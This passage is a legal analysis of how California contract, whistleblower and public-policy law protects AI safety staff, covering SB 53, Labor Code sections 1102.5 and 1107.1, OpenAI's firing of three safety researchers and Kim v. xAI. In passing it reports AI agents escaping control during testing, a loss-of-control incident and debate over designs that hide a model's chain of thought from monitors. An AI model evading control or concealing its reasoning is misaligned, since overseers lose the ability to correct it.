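Without a contract, the tester could try promissory estoppel, which enforces some promises because a person reasonably relied on them and suffered a loss. The promise must be clear. For example, OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. If the team never received that computing power, a researcher who could prove that they had turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge might have some basis for a claim. A court would probably award money for the lost salary and be reluctant to order the company to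 provide the computing power.

### Enforcing someone else's contract

A developer may also make a safety promise in a real contract with someone else, such as an auditor, a large customer or a government agency. California lets a third person enforce a contract made expressly for that person's benefit. The modern test comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). Sharmalee Goonewardene claimed that her employer had underpaid her, and also sued ADP, the company that ran its payroll, for breaching its contract with the employer. A plaintiff in this position has to show three things:

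1. The contract would in fact benefit them.
2. Providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties. It is not enough that they knew it might follow.
3. Letting the plaintiff sue is consistent with the aims of the contract and the parties' reasonable expectations.

Goonewardene's claim failed because the Court held that an employer hires a payroll company for its own benefit and can sue the company if it does the job badly.

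Suppose a developer promises an auditing organisation, by contract, not to release a model until the auditor has tested it. The developer's own tester would benefit from the promise, as would everyone else whom a dangerous model might hurt. Protecting the public might even be a motivating purpose of the contract, particularly if the auditor is a nonprofit whose mission is safety. The third condition would be the hardest to meet, because the company is unlikely to have expected the contract to give every member of the public a right to sue, and the auditor can enforce it. Confidentiality clauses would make the plaintiff's reading even less plausible.

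Government contracts raise a similar problem. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), businesses had taken federal money to create jobs for disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles and allegedly failed to create them. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, even though the jobs were meant for them, because the government had intended the contracts to serve a public purpose, not to make the businesses liable to each resident. If a developer promised a federal agency that it would test its models before release, an ordinary citizen probably could not sue to enforce that promise either.

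These obstacles come from the wording and the circumstances of particular contracts, so the parties can remove most of them. A contract between a developer and an auditor could contain a clause such as this:

> The Developer will not release any model until the Auditor has completed the tests in Schedule 1 and delivered its report. The Developer makes this promise in exchange for the Auditor's services. The parties intend it to benefit the members of the Developer's safety testing team, each of whom may enforce it by seeking an injunction. The parties may not amend or cancel this clause for a model once testing of that model has begun.

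The list of tests makes the promise definite, and the exchange supplies consideration. Naming the people who may sue meets the second and third conditions of *Goonewardene*, and limiting them to a small group makes the developer more likely to agree. The clause's last sentence matters because California law otherwise lets the contracting parties cancel a contract before the third person enforces it. The developer's promise to hold back a release also helps, because judges find it easier to forbid an act than to supervise the quality of a test. The developer could still release a model after a damning report, unless the parties also agreed on what counts as a pass.

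A developer could put a similar promise in its employment contracts, but few have a commercial reason to do so. Employees would be parties to those contracts, so they would not have to pass the third-party test.

### Should more people be able to sue?

The best argument for wider standing is that courts usually wait for an injury and then make the defendant pay for it. That works badly for a danger that could kill thousands of people at once, because money cannot undo the harm and the developer may not have enough of it. The law is supposed to prevent such an event, but a suit that needs an injured plaintiff cannot begin until it has happened. The people who know most about a missed safeguard cannot ask a court to enforce it, and the one official who can may not know about the lapse, may have other priorities, or may face political pressure. The Los Angeles Times cites a count that puts California's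 AI-related venture capital at $366 billion in 2026, and this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. SB 53's penalties are small beside such sums, with a maximum of $1 million, which Gallagher contrasts with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. An injunction that delayed a release could cost a developer far more than the fine.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, already lets people sue without showing an injury. It requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Any person may sue over a breach "in the public interest" after giving prosecutors and the business 60 days' notice, if no prosecutor has taken up the case. The plaintiff keeps a quarter of any penalty.

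Opponents reply that private enforcers choose cases for their own reasons. Before Proposition 64, some lawyers used the Unfair Competition Law to sue many small businesses over trivial breaches and then demand settlements, and businesses complain of similar suits under Proposition 65. An AI developer's competitors could use safety suits to delay its releases, and discovery could expose details that help people attack its systems. Judges would also have to assess technical risks that experts disagree about. The Attorney General eventually sued OpenAI, which weakens the claim that a public enforcer will never act against an important local industry.

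Careful drafting could deal with much of this. A statute could require notice to the Attorney General, offer no share of the penalties, let judges hear sensitive evidence in private, and limit the right to sue to covered employees and recognised auditors. Under such a statute, the judge would only have to decide whether the developer had done an evaluation it promised, not whether the model was safe.

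A harder objection is that SB 53 lets developers write the promises that a court would then enforce. The more people who can sue over a framework, the more reason a developer has to put little in it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already separated their legal frameworks from their fuller voluntary policies, even though only the Attorney General can seek penalties. If legislators added a private right of action and changed nothing else, the next frameworks might well be vaguer. Wider standing would therefore do the most good if the law also set minimum standards, such as a fixed list of evaluations to complete before release.

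## California's whistleblower statutes for AI company employees

A tester who cannot sue over a missing evaluation can still report it, and two sections of California's Labor Code forbid the developer to punish the tester for doing so. Section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry, but only when they report a suspected breach of law. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, protects only some employees of AI developers, but it also covers reports of catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law.

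### Reporting a breach of law

Under section 1102.5, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The belief can be mistaken, but it must be honest and one that a reasonable person who knew the same facts could share.

The employee must also report the breach to the right person or body. Outside the company, this can be any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. Inside the company, it can be someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the breach. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knows about the breach. This helps safety staff, whose managers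 often know about a skipped test before anyone complains.

Until recently, employees of AI developers often had no legal violation to report, because few laws dealt with catastrophic risk. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, SB 53 now allows any employee to report a developer for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, omitting required information from a transparency report, or departing from its own published framework.

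The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have published a summary of its loss-of-control assessment for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says it complied. An OpenAI employee who took the same concern to the Attorney General would probably be protected under the "reasonable cause" standard even if a judge later sided with the company, because the argument is reasonable.

Section 1102.5 also covers reports of violations that do not involve SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company misled customers and the public about how closely it monitored its models. The allegation is based partly on the Unfair Competition Law, a state statute, so an employee who reported a gap between the company's assurances and its practice could rely on section 1102.5 without estimating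 how many people might die.

Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but refusing is riskier than reporting. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court required the employee to show that the activity would actually have broken the law. The section also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. A developer might invoke this exception against someone who gave model designs to an agency. Section 1107.1 contains no such exception.

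An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover damages and attorney's fees. While the case is pending, the employee can ask for a temporary injunction, for example to get the job back. Employers can also face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports, with reasonable cause, either a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial" danger to the public that stems from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is new, and it protects an employee who reports a dangerous model even if the developer published every required document and followed its framework.

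The definition of catastrophic risk in the text on FindLaw sets a high threshold for harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) but almost none for probability. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths might therefore qualify, while a near-certainty of 40 deaths with no other casualties and little property damage would not.

All of the harm must also come from a single incident. LawAI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of people through separate events and still not meet the definition. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but not if a person directs it, however large it is. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that lawful government activity can be deadly, citing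 nuclear tests in Nevada.

The employee does not have to prove that any of this would happen, because reasonable cause is enough. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to demonstrate the scale of the damage in advance. But an employee deciding whether to speak still has to guess how a judge would later assess the likely casualties of an event that has never happened, and some people will stay silent because of that uncertainty.

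Section 1107.1 lists only two recipients for disclosures outside the company, the Attorney General and "a federal authority". Luskin complains that the text does not specify whether it means California's Attorney General or the federal one. This probably makes no difference, since the federal Attorney General is a federal authority. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, a question both Luskin and LawAI raise. Neither section explicitly protects disclosure to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

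| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Any employee, in any industry | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| What they can report | A breach of law, including SB 53 | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency; a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General; a federal authority |
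| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee; an employee who can investigate, discover or correct the breach | A person with authority over the employee; a covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem |
| Remedies | Damages, civil penalty, attorney's fees, injunction | Attorney's fees, injunction and probably damages |

The injunction provision in section 1107.1 is fairly generous to employees. According to FindLaw's text, a judge should grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order. The section mentions attorney's fees but not damages or back pay, and Luskin expects companies to litigate over the omission. Greenberg Traurig assumes in its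 summary that damages are available. That seems the better reading, because the section refers to a "successful action" by a plaintiff and makes its remedies cumulative with those under other state laws.

### Who is a covered employee?

The act does not specify how much responsibility for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents makes someone a covered employee, or whether that responsibility has to appear in their job description.

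LawAI describes a broad and a narrow reading of which employees are covered. The broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, because critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights, and security staff are responsible for preventing theft. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or even just the members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects a court may have to decide.

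The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident favours the broad reading of who is covered. Under SB 53's incident-reporting provisions, unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, whereas the Labor Code also includes damage to property or loss of it. An engineer who guards the weights against theft therefore fits the Labor Code's wording quite naturally. But legislators deliberately replaced a much wider definition of covered employees with the current one, so a judge is unlikely to accept a reading that includes nearly the whole staff. It is less clear whether the wording covers an engineer who runs training jobs or a product manager who sets release dates.

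The definition also affects who can receive a protected report. Section 1107.1 protects an employee who warns a colleague other than a superior only if that colleague is also a covered employee. A narrow reading would therefore reduce both the number of protected employees and the number of people they could safely warn.

An employee who is unsure of their status is better protected if the report also identifies a suspected breach of law, because section 1102.5 then applies regardless of that status. Both sections protect only employees, not contractors.

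### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report internally and anonymously. The developer must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share each report and its response with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in that report.

An employee can use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a breach, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. This gap can leave honest but careless employees unprotected. For example, a security engineer might misread a log and report that someone had stolen a model's weights, when a quick look at a second log would have shown that nobody had. The engineer would have used the channel properly, but if the company worked out who sent the report and dismissed the engineer,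 the engineer might have no claim under section 1107.1. LawAI, which identified this gap, adds that the act does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the reporter, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel.

Another gap may arise if a company lawyer runs the channel, because the lawyer usually has no authority over the reporter and may not be a covered employee. Section 1102.5 would still protect an employee who reported a breach of law, since it covers reports to any colleague who can investigate. If the employee reported only a danger, they would have to argue that handling such reports makes the lawyer responsible for "addressing" the risk, and therefore a covered employee. This is a good argument, but a developer could avoid the dispute by naming a suitable recipient.

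Employees can instead call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The office must keep a caller's identity and information confidential during its initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, though LawAI criticises the official channels for not guaranteeing confidentiality. The public also cannot obtain whistleblower reports to the Attorney General through a records request. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports, which should give the first official indication of how many people use the law.

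It is less clear what reporting a danger would achieve if the developer has broken no law. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in that case.

### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for a warning, so a case often depends on who has to prove the reason. Under section 1102.6, which governs claims under section 1102.5, the proof has two steps:

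1. The employee must show that the protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The report does not have to be the main reason.
2. The employer must then show that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if the employee had never made the report. The standard here is clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the employer's account must be highly probable.

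The California Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, a sales representative for a paint manufacturer, alleged that a supervisor had ordered staff to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours so that the shop would have to discount it and the manufacturer would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and was later dismissed. The company said the reason was poor performance. A federal trial judge ruled against Lawson under an older test from discrimination law, in which the employer only has to state a legitimate reason and the employee must then prove that it is a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that this test does not apply to section 1102.5. An employee can therefore win even if the employer's stated reason is genuine, as long as the report also contributed to the decision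 and the employer cannot prove it would have made the same decision anyway.

Suppose a tester who is often late reports a missing evaluation, and the developer dismisses the tester two weeks later, citing the lateness. The tester would probably lose under the older test. Under section 1102.6, an email in which a manager complained about the report might be enough for the first step. The developer would then have to show that it would have dismissed the tester for lateness alone, which would be hard if it had tolerated the same lateness in others.

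Employers can still win, sometimes without a trial. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), an appeals court applied section 1102.6 and ruled for the county, which had strong evidence of an employee's insubordination and dishonesty.

Section 1107.1 uses almost the same words as section 1102.6 for both steps, so courts will probably read them the same way.

### How legislators narrowed the bill

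The San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. An analysis of the 2 September 2025 version, published by the California Legislature, still described protections for "employees and contractors". On 5 September an amendment limited section 1107.1 to covered employees. According to the legislative tracker Plural, both houses had approved the final bill by 13 September.

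The late changes to the bill were meant "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The sponsors also took seriously the developers' fear of losing trade secrets and of public disputes with whistleblowers.

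In a letter quoted in the Senate's final floor analysis, the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project and its allies, argued that the bill still followed advice from the governor's expert group by protecting reports of risks that break no law. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, called this "a very bold new step". The Public Press replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect people who report safety hazards that may not be illegal, including contractors.

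The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning", and Luskin objected that it left out employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. These criticisms seem stronger than the sponsors' argument about trade secrets. Section 1107.1 protects reports to the government and within the company, not leaks to newspapers, so covering more employees would not have allowed anyone to publish a secret. Developers would, however, have faced more lawsuits and investigations, which may better explain their opposition.

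Some critics misread the final text. The Public Press reported that, except for predictions of a catastrophe, the law protects warnings only after harm has happened, and its comparison table lists warnings before harm as "not protected". The mistake comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm. But the Labor Code uses that definition to define who is covered, not what they may report. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, before anybody is hurt.

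### Changes since 2025, and the developers covered

The 2026 legislative session appears to have left the whistleblower sections unchanged. The legal database Counsel Stack lists only the original 2025 enactment for section 1107.1. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a review of the session by the law firm WilmerHale, focuses on AI audits, data brokers, privacy suits and children's safety. A bill introduced in February would have amended section 1102.5, but BillTrack50 describes the change as nonsubstantive.

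New laws, such as California's rules on companion chatbots for children, can still widen the protection indirectly, because employees can report violations of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. If that became law, an employee who found that nobody was monitoring a model in training could report a breach of the law without having to predict a catastrophe.

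Section 1107.1 applies to any frontier developer, a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only those with enough revenue to count as large must provide the anonymous channel. In January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is now out of date. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently considers itself covered, and Google and Meta almost certainly exceed both thresholds. The act creates no public register of covered developers, so an employee of a smaller developer may have to estimate the company's training compute to know whether section 1107.1 applies. Section 1102.5 requires no such estimate because it applies to every employer.

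### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI's first explanation was that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

The fullest account is a later Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Balesni campaigned inside OpenAI against designs that would stop people from reading a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni wrote a similar one. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's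 outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it.

On 1 September the news site The Information published claims about the design of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

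OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a company statement referring to misconduct "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

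The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), their joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they say they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

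The three worked on safety teams, so they have a good case for being covered employees. Korbak probably has the best one, because he worked directly on a serious loss-of-control incident. Whether either section protects each of their communications depends on its recipient and content.

| Communication | Recipient on the statutory lists? | Qualifying content? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balesni posts Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel that includes OpenAI's chief scientist | Probably | Doubtful |
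| Balesni discusses his own proposal with a senior executive | Probably | Arguable |
| Balesni discusses it with a board member | Arguable | Arguable |
| Balesni sends Greenblatt a version without company secrets | No | Does not matter |
| Korbak complains internally that METR will get too little access | Probably | Doubtful |
| Korbak messages Greenblatt about the METR investigation | No | Does not matter |
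| Wang tells an executive that she opened a sensitive email | Probably | No |
| Wang signs a public letter calling for slower AI development | No | Does not matter |

A senior executive very likely has authority over a researcher. Whether a board member does is less certain, since directors normally act together and do not give orders to individual staff. But section 1107.1 requires large developers to share anonymous reports with their directors, which suggests that legislators saw directors as proper people to hear about these dangers.

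Greenblatt, Redwood Research and METR are not on either list. They are not government bodies, and they had no authority over the researchers. METR had permission to investigate, but both sections require an internal investigator to be an employee. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt. Such authorisation would not make Greenblatt a statutory recipient, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to present the contact as a serious offence.

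OpenAI could also describe Balesni's internal proposal as a contribution to a debate about industry policy, not as information about a specific danger. Balesni could answer that OpenAI was considering designs that would make its models harder to control, and that the act lists a model evading control as an incident. His belief would not look unreasonable. In 2025, he and Korbak led a paper on the value of monitoring a model's reasoning, with co-authors from OpenAI's leadership. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Korbak's complaint about METR's access would be weaker unless he could show that the restrictions breached a commitment in OpenAI's framework.

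Some of the researchers' own statements would help OpenAI in court. Korbak says the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, and Balesni says it told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Neither section would protect them if those were the only reasons, so they would need to prove that their internal warnings also contributed. The timing helps their case a little, because Balesni was pressing his proposal only weeks before the investigation. But the leak is an obvious alternative explanation, and OpenAI questioned other employees too.

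If a judge or jury found that the warnings contributed, OpenAI would have to meet the higher standard of proof. It would need to produce the policies it relied on and explain how it treated other people who broke them. Korbak says disappearing messages are a common security practice in Silicon Valley, so evidence that OpenAI had tolerated them elsewhere could be damaging. The absence of a written explanation could also be damaging, though California does not generally require an employer to give one.

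Wang's claim looks the most difficult, because the public accounts do not describe a specific internal warning for which OpenAI might have punished her. Signing the public letter is unlikely to explain her dismissal by itself, since over a thousand people from top AI companies signed it, according to KJZZ. The joint letter that the three sent to OpenAI's board and safety committees in October cannot help any of them, because they wrote it after losing their jobs.

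As of early December 2026, none of the three was publicly known to have filed a claim, but a complaint to the Labor Commissioner or a private arbitration might not become public.

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the case. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise could go further than California law if it covered conversations with outside safety groups. The representatives called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but that description does not affect whether they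 meet the statutory conditions.

Two other OpenAI employees mentioned in the letter fit those conditions better. Months before the Hugging Face attack, they reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives are suitable recipients, and the warning concerned a specific failure that could let a model escape control. If OpenAI had dismissed either employee for the warning, that person would probably have had a stronger claim than Wang, Korbak or Balesni.

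## Wrongful dismissal against public policy

In California, a claim under the public policy exception to at-will employment is called a *Tameny* claim, after the case that established it. It is separate from the whistleblower statutes, can lead to punitive damages, and protects some people whom sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 of the Labor Code do not cover. But the employee has to connect the dismissal to a law, and many warnings about AI are hard to connect to one.

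### What counts as public policy

Gordon Tameny had worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield for fifteen years when it fired him in 1975. He alleged that he had refused to help it fix gasoline prices by illegally pressuring independent service stations. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court let him sue in tort (the law of civil wrongs), not only for breach of contract. The court reasoned that an employer's duty not to fire someone for refusing to commit a crime comes from the law itself, whatever the contract provides.

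*Tameny* left open where judges should look for public policy. In *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), a sales manager said that his employer had pushed him out for supporting a colleague's complaint of sexual harassment and refusing to mislead state investigators about it. The Court upheld a $1.34 million verdict, but ruled that the policy must be based on a constitution or a statute. Otherwise, it reasoned, judges would be enforcing their own views and employers could not know the rules in advance.

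*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) added some regulations to the sources of public policy that can support a claim. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and complained to managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. No statute covered those inspections in detail, but federal safety regulations did, and the Court held that these were enough because they implemented a statute meant to keep air travel safe. It also confirmed that an employee who reasonably suspected a violation need not prove that one occurred.

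*Stevenson v. Superior Court* (1997) sets out the test that courts use:

1. A constitutional or statutory provision must support the policy. After *Green*, a regulation can also do so if it carries out a statute's fundamental policy.
2. The policy must benefit the public, and not just the employee or the employer. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), a manager lost this claim after warning his company that the FBI was investigating his new boss for embezzling from a previous employer, because only the company had an interest in knowing.
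3. The policy must have been well established when the employer dismissed the employee.
4. The policy must be fundamental and substantial, so a breach of a minor technical rule will not do.

### Why "this model is dangerous" is not enough

In *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007), a teacher had reported that a football coach recommended a nutritional supplement to a student. A jury found for the teacher, but the appeal court reversed because no statute or regulation made the coach's advice a matter of fundamental public policy, however sensible the teacher's worry about the student's health may have been.

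To bring this claim, a tester who tells managers only that a model could help someone make a virus must point to a law that required the developer to address that danger, even though everyone agrees that mass death is bad. This requirement works better in established industries such as aviation, where decades of accidents have produced detailed regulations, than in AI, where products change faster than the law.

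Several laws could now supply the public policy, most obviously SB 53. If a manager fires a tester for refusing to leave an alarming result out of a published risk summary, the case looks a lot like *Tameny*. Consumer protection law could support an employee who objects to false claims about a chatbot's safety. Computer crime laws could help someone who refuses to restart a test after learning that its agents are breaking into other companies' systems, though most of these offences require knowledge or intent.

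An employee might also argue that section 1107.1 establishes a public policy in favour of reporting catastrophic dangers, even when no law has been broken. A covered employee could probably rely on the section in this way. For anyone else, *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994) is a serious obstacle. California's ban on age discrimination exempted employers with fewer than five employees, and the state Supreme Court refused to let an employee of such a business get around the exemption with a public policy claim. A developer would argue that legislators made a similar choice by limiting section 1107.1 to covered employees.

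### What the claim adds to the statutes

A successful *Tameny* plaintiff can recover lost earnings, damages for emotional distress and punitive damages. The law is less settled on whether a plaintiff can recover punitive damages under section 1102.5 alone.

To get punitive damages, the employee must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. A company is liable for these damages only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent" committed or approved the wrong, or knowingly employed a dangerous person. A managing agent is someone with enough independent authority to set company policy. A dismissal by a founder would usually meet this condition, while one by a junior team leader might not.

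The claim also has no fixed list of recipients to whom a disclosure must be made. Balesni and Korbak, two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in September 2026, could argue that it covers their conversations with outside safety researchers. But a judge may be reluctant to protect disclosures to recipients the legislature left off both statutory lists. Balesni and Korbak would also still have to name the law their warnings concerned.

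The statutes are better for employees in other respects, so most plaintiffs bring both kinds of claim. A public policy claim requires the forbidden reason to have been a substantial motive for the dismissal, whereas a contributing reason is enough under section 1102.5. A public policy claim also carries no automatic right to attorney's fees.

### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim's suit against xAI and its owner SpaceX, filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, is the most developed attempt so far to apply these rules to a frontier AI developer. The details below are allegations from his lawyers' filing, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

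Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. In December he became head of research tools and began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, who allegedly told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". Over the next nine months Kim raised concerns with Ba, the company's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks and others. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, and Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. In August he sent the legal department a report on racial bias in the model.

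On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Elon Musk on the project and planned to present it to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday, Ba told Kim that the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that Ba had no basis for firing him. Hendrycks later told Kim that he had argued with Ba again that night and that Ba kept changing the reason for the dismissal.

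Kim sues for retaliation under Labor Code sections 1102.5 and 98.6, dismissal against public policy, violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and breach of the duty of good faith implied in his contract. In the last claim, he alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

Kim could not rely on SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September, two weeks after Ba fired him, and which took effect the following January. It was therefore not an established policy at the time, and the complaint does not cite it. His lawyers had to look for older laws, some of which fit his warnings better than others.

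| Alleged warning | Date | Law the complaint relies on | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI gives safety too few resources | December 2024 | None in particular | Poorly |
| Grok could help users make bombs or bioweapons | January and July 2025 | A federal crime of teaching people to make such weapons | Doubtful |
| Grok treats racial groups differently | June to September 2025 | A California statute on generative AI | Arguable |
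| xAI misrepresents Grok as safe and unbiased | Not given | Consumer protection and unfair competition laws | Well, if Kim actually raised it |

Kim cites a clause of the weapons law, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, that applies only if the person giving the information knows that the recipient intends to use it for a violent federal crime. According to the complaint, Kim thought xAI "knew or had reason to know" of such users. Having reason to know is a weaker condition than the knowledge the clause requires, and a chatbot company seldom knows what a particular user intends. Kim does not have to prove that xAI committed the crime, but he has to show that it was reasonable to suspect xAI of committing it.

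California's statute on generative AI, section 11549.63 of the Government Code, seems much closer to Kim's concerns. It declares that "no individual or group should be discriminated against" in the development or use of AI, and it calls for guardrails against risks such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. It had been in force for more than eight months when Ba fired Kim. But it belongs to an act mainly about the state government's own use of AI, and the passage the complaint quotes does not order private companies to do anything. xAI can argue that a statement of principles is too general to support the claim, and that no employer could have known what it required. Kim can answer that the policy only has to rest on a statute, and that legislators stated their aims very clearly. I think a judge could rule for either side. Citing the Unruh Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate against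 customers, would have given the bias claim a firmer basis, although that act usually requires intentional discrimination.

The consumer laws forbid companies from claiming that a product has qualities it lacks, a well-established policy that plainly benefits the public. The complaint says that Kim believed xAI was misleading consumers in this way, but its account of the events does not describe him telling anyone. If he has an email in which he raised this concern, this could become his best argument.

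The complaint also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened. This is its most specific allegation of lawbreaking, but the complaint does not allege that Kim reported the matter, so the allegation is mainly evidence of Ba's attitude.

Kim's evidence on why he was fired looks stronger than his choice of laws. Ba fired him three days after the meeting with Musk and only weeks after the report to the legal department. Under section 98.6, a dismissal within 90 days of a protected complaint creates a presumption of retaliation that the employer can rebut, according to the law firm DDG's analysis of a different case. Hendrycks could be an important witness, but xAI would point out that he co-founded the Center for AI Safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)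 says the nonprofit made Kim its president days before he sued. Ba's rank as a co-founder should help Kim if the case gets as far as punitive damages.

xAI and SpaceX did not comment when Kim sued, and as of early December 2026 neither a defence nor a ruling on his claims had been reported. In another California dismissal case, SpaceX sought private arbitration. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports that a federal appeals court refused on 10 November because the engineers alleged sexual harassment. Kim alleges none, so that ruling would not help him if he signed an arbitration agreement.

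If xAI had dismissed Kim a year later on the same facts, his legal position would be much better. As a member of the safety team, he would probably be a covered employee, and his July warning about bioweapons would qualify as a report of a catastrophic danger if he had reasonable cause for it. He would still have to rely on another law for his reports on racial bias.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

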